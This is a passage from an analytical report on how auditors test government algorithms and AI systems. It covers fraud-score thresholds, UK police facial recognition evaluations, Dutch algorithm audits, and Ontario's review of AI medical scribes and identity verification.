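The agencies also have to mean the same thing by "fraud". If X counts every overpayment and Y counts only cases where staff can prove intent, 30% and 34% measure different things. The auditor could check this by asking caseworkers from both agencies to classify the same 100 files independently.

### Designing the comparison

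A fair comparison of X and Y has five parts:

1. Record each agency's configuration, including its instructions to staff, and the dates on which any of it changed.
2. Run every configuration on a common test set, so that differences in the results can't come from differences in the claims.
3. Report results at several thresholds, including those that neither agency uses at present.
4. Test each configuration on a sample of the agency's own claims.
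5. Change one element at a time to find out what causes the remaining differences.

Some public bodies already publish part of the record. A UK government log, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, gives the threshold and the numbers of cameras, people on the watchlist, alerts and faces seen for each deployment. In one three-day deployment at Holyhead, the system compared 2,038 faces with a watchlist of 1,942 at a threshold of 0.64 and raised no alerts. The log doesn't list the software version, which an auditor would need. The zero recorded for incorrect alerts at Holyhead also calls for some caution, because a system with a true false-alert rate of 1 in 2,000 would raise no false alerts among 2,038 faces more than a third of the time.

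The common test set should include claims from both agencies, and people who haven't seen the scores should settle the correct answer for each claim in advance. The set can contain a higher share of fraud than either agency sees, because the auditor measures fraudulent and honest claims separately. But the extra fraud raises the share of flags that are right, so the test's figure is a poor guide to either agency's. If half the test claims were fraudulent, 89% of flags would be right at the low threshold, compared with 30% at X and 14% at Y. To estimate the share for each agency, the auditor should combine *c* and *f* from the test with that agency's own rate of fraud.

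A shared test can also put one configuration at an unfair disadvantage. If Y's version of the model uses a field that X never collects, that field will be blank in X's claims. The auditor should look at the results for each agency's claims separately before combining them.

If one agency has retrained the model, the same threshold may flag a different share of honest claims. The auditor can instead set each version's threshold so that both flag the same share, say 2%, and see which catches more fraud.

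When an auditor changes one element at a time, the effect attributed to each depends on the order of the changes. Suppose the auditor wants to explain why 30% of flags are right at X and 34% at Y. Starting from Y, lowering the threshold takes the figure from 34% to 14%, and raising the rate of fraud to X's level then brings it up to 30%. In this order, the threshold accounts for a fall of 20 points. If the auditor raises the rate of fraud first, the figure goes from 34% to 57%, and lowering the threshold then accounts for a fall of 27 points. Both answers are correct, because changing the threshold has a bigger effect on this figure where fraud is more common. The auditor should report all four combinations, as in the table for X and Y, and can give the threshold's average effect (about 23 points) if readers need a single number.

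Six elements with two versions each would give 64 combinations. Most elements can run automatically, but staff response can't. To test staff response, the auditor could give caseworkers from both agencies the same flagged files and compare how many claimants each group would ask for documents.

### One police database at five thresholds

The facial recognition software used by British police has been tested at several thresholds. Police forces share the Police National Database, which contains about 19 million custody photographs. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and the software returns similar faces. Police and other agencies make around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

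The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the database's software, made by Cognitec. The laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, used pictures of 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody photographs. It made 3,513 searches for people whose photograph was in the collection and 3,914 for people whose photograph wasn't, so any match in the second group was false.

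| Threshold | Correct person found | False match, everyone | False match, Black women | False match, White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

Reporting results at only one of these thresholds would be misleading. At 0.80, a search for a Black woman was almost 100 times as likely to return a false match as a search for a White woman, a difference of 10 percentage points. At 0.70, it was only about five times as likely, but the difference was 57 percentage points. At 0.90, there were no false matches, but the software found the correct person in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for White people and 87% for Black people.

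A false match usually harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the picture. The laboratory therefore also examined whose photographs the software returned, which depended partly on whom the police were looking for. With equal numbers of searches for each group, 34% of searches for people who were not in the database returned somebody at a threshold of 0.70. When the laboratory adjusted the mix to match the people police arrest, who are mostly White men, the figure fell to 13%. Two forces with the same software and threshold could therefore get very different rates of false matches because they investigate different people.

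Managers have already raised the database's threshold once and then reversed the change. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. The higher threshold lasted about a month, until forces complained that they were getting too few leads.

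The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show whether the forces were right to complain. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed every false match and lost only about 7 of every 100 correct ones. If police searches behaved the same way, most of the missing leads would have been wrong. But police pictures are often worse than the generally good ones used in the test. The inspectorate found that some users submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. Correct matches from such pictures would get lower scores, so a high threshold would remove more of them. An auditor could settle this by rerunning past searches in which detectives later identified the person, using both thresholds, and counting the correct leads lost.

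Outsiders can't tell which row of the table applies, because the Home Office and the Council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold. The Home Office says the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use, provided the person is in the collection. That figure is consistent with a threshold of either 0.75 or 0.70, but false matches were two and a half times as common at 0.70. The live database is also about 100 times larger than the test collection, so each search has many more chances to find a lookalike.

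The UK's data protection regulator was not told about the bias either. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this "disappointing", given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police. The ICO had found out only the week before, more than a year after the police chiefs. A duty to report test results and threshold changes to regulators would have prevented this.

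The Home Office has since bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia, which the National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested using the same collection of volunteers' images. The Home Office says the new algorithm can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. Police will still need to choose one of those settings and keep to it. They can't reuse the old number, because each algorithm has its own scale, so a score of 0.80 from Cognitec's software isn't equivalent to 0.80 from Idemia's.

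### The same threshold on different streets

Live facial recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist of people the police want to find. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used it, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. Essex Police uses Corsight software with a threshold of 55.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of volunteers walking through crowds in London and Cardiff in summer 2022. The laboratory had already used this footage to test NEC's software for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. Because both products were tested on the same footage, differences between their results can't come from the weather or the crowd. But every filming day was bright and sunny, so the footage can't show how well either product works on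 a wet winter evening.

At a threshold of 55, Corsight's software recognised volunteers on the watchlist 89% of the time. The rate ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another in Piccadilly Circus. The laboratory points out that more Black volunteers took part on the Piccadilly day, and the software recognised Black men more often than any other group. The place, the day and the people all changed, so the footage can't be used to work out how much each affected the rate.

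The size of the watchlist matters as much as the threshold. College of Policing guidance suggests that fewer than 1 in 1,000 faces (0.1%) should cause a false alert. At a threshold of 50, the laboratory expects 0.267% of Black women's faces to cause false alerts with a watchlist of 18,000, but only 0.027% with a watchlist of 1,800. It therefore judged the software equitable at that threshold with the shorter list and inequitable with the longer one. If two forces reported only that they used Corsight at a threshold of 50, an auditor couldn't tell whether either met the standard.

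Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes how the force chose a threshold of 55. The force consulted Paul Taylor, the national Police Chief Scientific Adviser, who said that lowering the threshold to 51 would identify 1.7% more people, but that this was "not necessarily worth" a 0.23% increase in false alarms. The 0.23% figure appears to come from the laboratory's tests with a watchlist of 180,000. In a crowd of 30,000, it would mean about 69 more false alerts with a watchlist of that size, but fewer than one with a watchlist of 1,800. Taylor may still have been right, because differences between groups become statistically significant at 50, but the force should have calculated the increase using its own watchlist.

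The laboratory considered the software equitable at 55 because the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. That is weak evidence of equal treatment because the test produced only seven false alerts, even with about 180,000 photographs on the watchlist. Those alerts came from three volunteers, and the group averages imply that one Black woman accounted for five of them. Each volunteer walked past the cameras about ten times, but an auditor learns much less about a group from ten walks by one person than from one walk by each of ten people.

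A separate field test at the same threshold produced a very different result. University of Cambridge researchers used paid actors at Essex's deployments, and the system recognised only 50.7% of people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the researchers also found the system significantly more likely to identify Black people than people of other ethnicities. The force paused its deployments but later concluded from both studies that it could operate the system fairly at a threshold of 55.

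Essex's conclusion seems stronger than the evidence supports. The laboratory also found that the software recognised Black men most often (94%, against 86% for White men), but its test was too small to rule out chance. The detection rates in the two studies are almost 40 points apart, and the threshold can't be the reason. The gap could come from the software version, the cameras, the lighting or the method of counting. An auditor could start by running the Cambridge version of the software on the laboratory's footage. If it still recognised about 89% of people, the version wouldn't explain the gap, and the auditor could look at conditions on the street.

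Results from actual deployments don't solve the problem. POST reports that, at a threshold of 0.6, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct. That share is high, but it doesn't count wanted people who walked past without an alert. It also depends on how many wanted people were in the crowd, just as X's 30% depends on how much fraud there is at X.

### A risk score with local cut-offs

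Courts in many parts of the United States use the Public Safety Assessment when they decide whether to release someone before trial. It turns nine facts about the person's age, current charge and record into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The scoring is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction draws up its own table of what the scores should lead to.

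Suppose one county recommends electronic monitoring for anyone who scores 4 or more, and another sets the cut-off at 6. If people on monitoring in the first county miss court less often, this may be because the group includes many people with scores of 4 and 5. Comparing people with the same score is fairer, but it can still mislead because monitoring itself may change whether people come to court. An auditor could partly avoid this problem by comparing people who scored 3, whom neither county monitors. If their attendance rates also differ, the score probably means something different in the two counties, or the courts treat people differently in some other way.

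### Should agencies share settings?

Staffing is the most practical argument for local tuning. If Y has enough caseworkers to check 300 claims a month, the high threshold suits it. The low threshold would flag 1,140 claims a month, which would take almost four months to check. Police workloads vary even more. The Metropolitan Police made 31,078 searches of the national database in 2023–24, 18 times as many as South Wales Police, according to figures from the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner. A force that makes a few searches a day can examine long lists of possible matches more easily than one that makes 85.

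Agencies also have different duties. Essex Police's watchlists include missing people who may be in danger as well as suspects. A false alert may be acceptable in a search for a lost child but not in a search for someone with an unpaid fine. Taylor allowed for this by advising the force not to set the threshold below 50 unless there was an exceptional need to identify as many people as possible.

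Agencies may also need different thresholds to apply the same principle consistently. At X, moving from the high threshold to the low one catches 150 more frauds and flags 760 more honest people, or about five honest people for each extra fraud. At Y, the same move catches 60 more frauds and flags 784 more honest people, or about 13 for each extra fraud. If both agencies accepted up to ten unnecessary checks for each extra fraud caught, X would choose the low threshold and Y the high one.

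The first argument for common settings is fairness to claimants. An honest person at X has a 10% chance of being flagged, while an honest person at Y has a 2% chance. If both agencies pay the same national benefit under the same law, it is hard to justify to someone at X that they face five times the risk because their neighbours commit more fraud. Common settings also make auditing cheaper, since one thorough test can serve every agency, and they stop a manager from quietly lowering a threshold to meet a target.

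Which argument is stronger depends on what the agencies owe people. Getting value for money is a reason to use different thresholds, while treating honest claimants equally means giving them an equal chance of being flagged. But a common threshold doesn't guarantee an equal chance. The same threshold on Corsight's software gives ten times as many false alerts when the watchlist is ten times as long, and a benefits model may flag more honest people in a university town. If equal treatment is the aim, government should set a common limit on results, such as flagging no more than 3% of honest claims. Each agency could then choose its own threshold within the limit and record its reasons. X would have to raise its threshold or improve its model, while Y could carry on as it is.

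The argument for one setting is much stronger when forces share a single national database. They search the same photographs with the same software, and the people who might become suspects don't choose which force runs the search. Forces could still make exceptions for urgent cases if an officer had to approve and log each one.

The UK Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) announces a law meant to let police use these technologies in a "repeatable and consistent manner", and a new independent body with powers to enforce standards. It doesn't specify whether those standards will include thresholds. If they cover only policies and training, two forces could still set different thresholds and produce very different rates of false alerts.

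### Extending a system to a new place or purpose

The comparison between X and Y suggests conditions an agency might set when it follows GAO's practice on expanding a system beyond its current use, such as by lending its model to another agency. Before using X's model to flag real claims, Y could run it for a month without showing anyone the scores, check a sample of claims by hand and choose a threshold from its own results. The agencies could also agree to stop the expansion if, for example, the model flagged more than 3% of Y's honest claims.

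A system needs a new test when its purpose changes, even if the software, threshold and population stay the same. Suppose Y adopted the low threshold to choose which files caseworkers should read, and managers later proposed suspending payment on every flagged claim. About 86% of the people whose payments were suspended would be honest.

Police may soon face a similar choice. The Home Office says that its tests of the replacement algorithm will inform the settings of the new national search service and its thinking about a possible national service for street checks by phone. In a database search, a false match mainly affects somebody whose photograph is on file, and two people normally review the result before anyone acts. In a street check, the officer may be facing the person the software has just misidentified, with much less time to look for other evidence. A threshold that works for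 database searches would therefore need separate testing for street checks.

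## What have published audits tested, and what did they find?

Auditors can re-run a government AI system, recalculate its results or compare its settings, but they have seldom done so in published audits. Most of these audits are management audits. Even when auditors examined a particular system, they often relied on tests done by others or on the agency's account of its own controls.

### Nine Dutch algorithms

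In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit applied the framework it had published the year before to nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies were using. Three met all the basic requirements, according to its *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). The audit is dated, since it predates ChatGPT and none of the nine used a language model, but it shows in detail how an audit office reached a verdict on each system.

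For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit looked for algorithms that had a large effect on people or businesses and that agencies were most likely to be using irresponsibly. It also wanted a mix of policy areas and technologies. In the full report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), the court warns that such a selection can't support conclusions about the government as a whole.

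The auditors reached each verdict in five steps:

1. They asked the agency to explain how it limited every risk in the framework, and to support this with documents.
2. At least two auditors rated each control as effective, partly effective or not effective, using the documents, interviews and what they observed during the interviews.
3. The agency commented on the ratings and could send more documents, and the auditors then rated the controls again.
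4. They rated the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective control meant a high risk unless the context or another safeguard reduced it.
5. They failed the algorithm if the remaining risk was high on one or more of the important points.

| What the algorithm does | Verdict | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Matches traffic offences to the vehicle owner's name and address | Pass | |
| Alerts municipalities to welfare payments that may need checking | Pass | |
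| Helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive | Pass | |
| Sorts businesses' applications for Covid support by risk | Fail | Weak IT controls |
| Helps assess applications for housing benefit | Fail | Weak IT controls |
| Helps assess applications for state pensions | Fail | Weak IT controls |
| Predicts where and when crime is likely (the police's Criminality Anticipation System, or CAS) | Fail | No check for bias; no privacy assessment; unnecessary data on nationality |
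| Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Fail | No recorded agreements with the outside developer |
| Checks the quality of passport photos | Fail | Outsourced software that the agency couldn't check; no privacy assessment |

A pass means that the agency had suitable controls, not that the algorithm got the right results. The traffic fines algorithm passed partly because the collection agency had a written agreement with the vehicle registry about service quality, and regularly monitored performance and disruptions. These are good reasons to expect accurate fines, but they don't show how many fines go to the wrong person. The court saw the models and could explain in outline how they worked, but the Algemene Rekenkamer report doesn't describe re-running any of them.

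The auditors found weaknesses that would have undermined a re-run. Six of the nine agencies couldn't tell whether only the right staff could access or change the algorithm and its data. If someone there had altered a rule, an auditor might never have found out who. Agencies also tended to assume that an algorithm was working if it produced no error messages. The court wanted them to compare inputs with outputs, because an application can disappear during processing without triggering an error.

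The court left some of the most important questions open. The Covid support model approved low-risk applications automatically and passed the others to an official, so no business lost its support through software alone. But the agency hadn't analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what they received, so the court concluded that nobody knew whether it was approving and rejecting the right applications. Most of the nine agencies also hadn't checked for bias, so the court couldn't rule it out. The court could have checked a sample of decisions itself, but it reported the gap and recommended that the agencies do so.

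It also pointed out that switching an algorithm off has a downside. The Dutch benefits service had stopped using another risk model in July 2020 because it broke data protection rules, and the privacy regulator found the model's use of nationality discriminatory. Without a model, the service needed more staff to check applications.

### What happened after the Dutch audit

The state secretary for digitisation asked the ministries' own information and privacy officers whether the six algorithms that failed could stay in use while the agencies fixed the problems. The officers replied that the risks were sufficiently under control for the time being, and the state secretary accepted this. Their reply is weaker evidence than an outside test because they worked for the organisations responsible for the algorithms. Several agencies rejected some of the findings. The court called the responses of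 the police and the justice ministry's migration directorate worrying, and wanted the responsible minister to make both organisations act.

Two years later, the Netherlands Court of Audit carried out a much broader management audit, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), which asked 70 organisations about their AI. They reported 433 systems that they were using or had used, 167 of them experimental. Only 5% of the 433 (about 22) were in the public algorithm register. For more than half, the organisations said they hadn't weighed opportunities against risks. The court also concluded that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk, presumably because a higher rating brings more duties.

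These figures depend on what the organisations chose to report. The study also left out military and intelligence systems and informal use of programs such as ChatGPT by staff, according to NL Times' *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems, risks often unclear* (2024). The true number of systems is therefore probably higher.

NL Times has reported that the police have since discontinued CAS. The audit may have contributed, but high costs or poor predictions could also explain the decision. In May 2026 the Algemene Rekenkamer published an audit of another police algorithm, iTrechter, which uses profiles. The police had objective information to justify the characteristics in the profiles that the auditors examined, which reduces the risk of direct discrimination. But they had done nothing to reduce the risk of indirect discrimination, a gap much like the missing bias check that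 led CAS to fail its audit four years earlier.

### The student grant algorithm

In 2023 Algorithm Audit, a non-governmental organisation rather than an audit office, tested the algorithm that the Dutch student finance agency had used to decide whose grants to check. According to Holstege and colleagues, the agency supplied data that the algorithm had processed, and the national statistics office supplied totals for students' countries of birth and origin. The auditors could therefore compare groups without learning any individual student's background.

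That test showed unequal treatment of students with a non-European migration background. In 2024 the education minister apologised on behalf of the government and announced €61 million in compensation. None of the nine algorithms in the court's 2022 audit led to a response on that scale. One reason for the larger response may be that the audit of the student algorithm measured its effects on people.

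The court noted in 2022 that six of the nine agencies used no variables such as nationality in their algorithms. The student finance algorithm would also have met that standard, so an auditor looking at its inputs would probably have missed the problem.

Holstege and colleagues audited the algorithm again with software meant for auditors who have no data on ethnicity. The software starts with all the students in one group, splits it according to their characteristics, and then repeatedly splits whichever group varies most in how often the algorithm called its members high-risk. It searches for groups in one part of the data and uses another part to test whether the differences are too large to be due to chance.

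The group the software ranked as worst affected had more students who were in vocational education, lived near their parents, or were aged 15 to 18 or 25 to 50. The algorithm gave higher scores to vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents, so the software had largely reproduced the algorithm's own rules. The researchers knew that these rules affected students with a non-European background more only because they had the totals from the statistics office. An auditor without such totals could use the software to decide which groups to investigate, but would need other evidence to show that an agency treats an ethnic group unequally.

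### Medical notes in Ontario

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, selected 20 approved vendors of AI scribes. These products record conversations between doctors and patients and turn them into medical notes. Health care providers can choose to buy from the approved vendors.

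Supply Ontario gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated appointments. The vendors produced notes with their own software and sent them in, and medical professionals judged whether the notes were accurate and complete. The auditors didn't run any of the products themselves. They read the evaluators' comments, and found errors in the notes from all 20 approved vendors:

- Products from 12 vendors recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
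- Products from nine vendors invented information. Some notes included blood tests that nobody had mentioned, or stated that there were "no masses found" when the recording contained nothing about this.
- Products from 17 vendors missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six of these did so in both.

The last of these problems therefore affected 23 of the 40 notes. That is a high proportion, but it comes from only two conversations, so it can't show how often the products make mistakes in real clinics. The auditors also had no error rate for doctors' own notes, which would be the natural comparison.

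The results may even make the products look better than they are, because the vendors produced the notes unobserved and only had to sign a statement that they hadn't edited them. If a product invented something in half of its notes, a vendor that ran it three times and submitted the best version would hide the problem seven times out of eight. The auditors recommended live demonstrations for this reason.

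They also showed that the errors had counted for little in the scoring, because accuracy was worth only 20 of the 530 points available. A presence in Ontario was worth 159. Vendors needed 371 points for approval, and one that scored nothing for accuracy, security or bias controls could still have reached 407. A vendor with no presence in Ontario would have needed full marks for everything else.

Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give accuracy and security more weight, arguing that the weights were appropriate once the mandatory criteria were included. That reply is unconvincing, because vendors could meet the mandatory criteria by declaring compliance. The agency did agree to set minimum scores in future, to require bias test results and to consider live demonstrations.

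Several doctors told the journalist Glauser that AI scribes are accurate when a physician reviews the notes, and that they free up time for patients. This is compatible with the auditors' findings, but it makes the review essential. Under Ontario's guidelines, doctors are supposed to check the notes, but the software didn't require them to confirm that they had. A missing detail is also harder to notice than a wrong one, especially at the end of a long day. An auditor could measure how well the review works by giving doctors recordings and notes with known errors and counting how many they correct.

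The same audit covered the Document Verification Service, which will use facial recognition to confirm people's identity before they use government services online. The auditors read two test reports from the vendor. The vendor had tested the system on 214 people, a group it described in its own report as "too small". A later test of whether the system could be fooled covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The ministry hadn't challenged either report.

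A sample of 214 provides very little evidence about minorities. A group making up 5% of the sample would have about 11 members. Even if the system verified all 11 correctly, its true failure rate for that group could be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. The ministry has since told the auditors that it is introducing the service in phases, with more diverse testers, and that people can verify their identity in person instead. The auditors haven't checked this but plan to in a follow-up after two years.

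### Audits of how governments manage AI

The rest of the Ontario audit examined management, with some evidence taken from computer logs rather than interviews. Between April and August 2025, 12,000 public servants visited about 400 AI websites. The auditors counted 244 of these sites as unsafe because Microsoft's security software had scored them five or less out of ten. Only 3% of staff had completed the government's course on using AI responsibly.

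The logs are better evidence than a manager's assurance that staff follow the rules. But the score came from Microsoft, which also sells Copilot, the only chatbot the government had approved. The 244 is a count of websites, so it doesn't show how often staff uploaded personal information to them, and the ministry had no controls to monitor that. The ministry says it has since blocked high-risk sites.

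The US Defense Department reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, and GAO looked at examples that included automatic target recognition and AI agents. GAO examined guidance, responsibilities and oversight rather than whether the software recognises the right targets. A 2022 plan had divided the work on responsible AI into 64 tasks and assigned them across the department. GAO found that the office in charge had problems with collaboration and staffing, and made recommendations on both in October 2026.

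These administrative matters are important because the department adopted a strategy in January 2026 that prioritizes speed, and somebody needs the time and authority to object if officials rush a system into use. The office also lost some seniority in August 2025, when it stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary. It is too early to judge the response to the October recommendations, but GAO has asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out earlier ones, which suggests that progress has been slow.

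Three other recent audits found similar gaps. The 2026 reports on the US Internal Revenue Service and Virginia's state government found weaknesses in how officials assess the risks of AI. In 2025 the Australian National Audit Office judged the Australian Taxation Office's arrangements for governing AI only partly effective. These findings show where harm could go unnoticed, but they can't establish whether any taxpayer or resident was harmed.

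The broadest of the management audits is EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026). EUROSAI is the European organisation of national audit offices, and 12 of its members took part: Albania, Estonia, France, Israel, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland. Israel's office led the work, which ran from May 2024 to December 2025. The offices voted to examine nine topics, ranging from budgets to information security, and wrote more than 92 questions about them. They then grouped the open-ended answers under common terms to make them easier to compare.

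The offices were asking how well prepared governments were, and the answers were mixed:

- Every country had a body responsible for overseeing AI, but only about half had published guidelines.
- Fewer than half could identify a clearly defined AI budget.
- Every country was short of AI experts, and all relied on outside companies for some of their computing infrastructure.
- Many governments reported that AI had made them more productive, but they didn't monitor their projects consistently, and their measures of success often dealt only with efficiency.

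The last finding is a reason for caution about the reported productivity gains. If nobody counts mistakes, a benefits office that processes claims faster with AI will look more efficient even if it makes more of them.

Some of the 12 offices couldn't get answers to every question, which weakens the audit. Outsiders also can't check all the work behind the comparison, because the joint report includes national audit reports from only six offices. One more office planned to publish by the end of 2026, and five hadn't confirmed that they would. The recommendations are for governments in general, so no single agency has to respond to them.

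### What the auditors obtained and ran

The most thorough test of a government system in recent years was probably the one on OxRec, the Dutch probation service's tool for predicting reoffending. Justice ministry inspectors carried it out, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026). The table includes them for comparison, although they don't work for an audit office. "None reported" means the published account of an audit mentions no such step.

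| Audit | Code, data or model obtained | Ran the system? | Reproduced a result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine Dutch algorithms (Algemene Rekenkamer) | Sight of the models, but not of the variables in the passport photo software | None reported | None reported |
| Dutch student grants (Holstege and colleagues) | Data that the algorithm had processed, plus totals on students' origins | None reported | Yes: a second analysis pointed to the same groups |
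| OxRec (Dutch justice inspectorate) | Published formulas, details of the software and its past versions | Yes: recalculated its scores for every possible set of answers | Yes: rebuilt the tool from its formulas and found three faults |
| AI scribes (Auditor General of Ontario) | Evaluators' comments on notes that vendors had produced | No | No |
| Online identity checks (Auditor General of Ontario) | Two of the vendor's test reports | No | No |
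| US Defense Department (GAO) | Guidance, officials' explanations and examples of AI use | None reported | None reported |
| Internal Revenue Service, Virginia and Australian Taxation Office | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Twelve European governments (EUROSAI) | Answers to a shared list of questions | None reported | None reported |

In this group, no public audit office is known to have run a system or reproduced its results. An outside organisation and a ministry's own inspectors came closest to doing so, and both found errors or unequal treatment that had lasted for years.

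That comparison is limited because the audits are not a random sample. The sample combines published audits of particular government systems with a selection of recent management audits from several countries. It leaves out classified work, and three of the eight rows are Dutch. Auditors may also have run tests they didn't write about, or wanted records they never got, as happened to GAO in its review of DOGE.

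The results also can't show what share of government AI works properly. The Dutch court picked algorithms it suspected were risky, so its six failures out of nine don't estimate the failure rate across the Dutch government. The student grant and OxRec cases are well known because the auditors found something wrong, and a test that found no faults would have attracted less attention.

### Do management audits reassure people too much?

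One criticism of management audits is that they can make people more confident in a system than the evidence justifies. Suppose the hypothetical benefits agency has a named owner for its model, a fairness policy, trained staff and a complete change log. It could do well in a management audit even though its model flags honest women almost twice as often as honest men. Its managers could then correctly tell the legislature that auditors had examined the system.

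The word "audited" can unintentionally mislead people about what was checked. In answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the government said that automated rules calculate €15.8 billion in benefits a year for 5.7 million households, and that the court had audited the rules for housing benefit. The court had assessed the controls and found the IT controls too weak, but its report doesn't indicate how many households receive the right amount. Someone who read only the government's answers might assume that the court had checked the amounts.

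Formal audit language can cause the same confusion. The Auditor General of Ontario obtained a "reasonable level of assurance", a standard auditing phrase, for the conclusion that the government's processes weren't consistently effective. That assurance doesn't cover the accuracy of any product on the approved list.

Management audits are useful because a missing inventory, owner or monitoring plan is a fault in itself and can also prevent anyone from testing the system later. For example, the supplier's contract for the Dutch passport photo software contained no clear agreements about the algorithm, so the agency couldn't find out which variables the software used or verify that it still worked as intended. The agency therefore had no way of knowing whether the software rejected photos of some nationalities more often than others. The court couldn't examine the variables either, but it could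 explain why and recommend better contracts.

Management audits also take less time than testing every system. If testing one system took one person three months, testing all 378 of the US Defense Department's reported uses of AI would take that person more than 94 years. A management audit can identify the most important uses and those with the weakest controls, so auditors know which to test first.

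I find this persuasive as a reason to begin with a management audit, but it doesn't justify stopping there when a test would be easy. Seven of the nine Dutch algorithms were technically simple, and the auditors had seen how they worked. The rules for housing benefit come from legislation, so the court could have recalculated a random sample of 300 decisions by hand. If none were wrong, that sample would be large enough to support an upper limit of 1% on the error rate.

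In Ontario, too, the auditors could have run a test if the vendors had cooperated. Playing the two recordings five times to each of the 20 products would have produced 200 notes, which a clinician spending 15 minutes on each could have checked in 50 hours. The results would have shown whether a product made the same mistake every time or only occasionally, and vendors couldn't have picked their best attempt.

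Where even a small test is impossible, the audit office can state next to its verdict that it didn't check whether the system's results were right. A minister would then find it harder to present a favourable audit of the system's management as proof that the system works.
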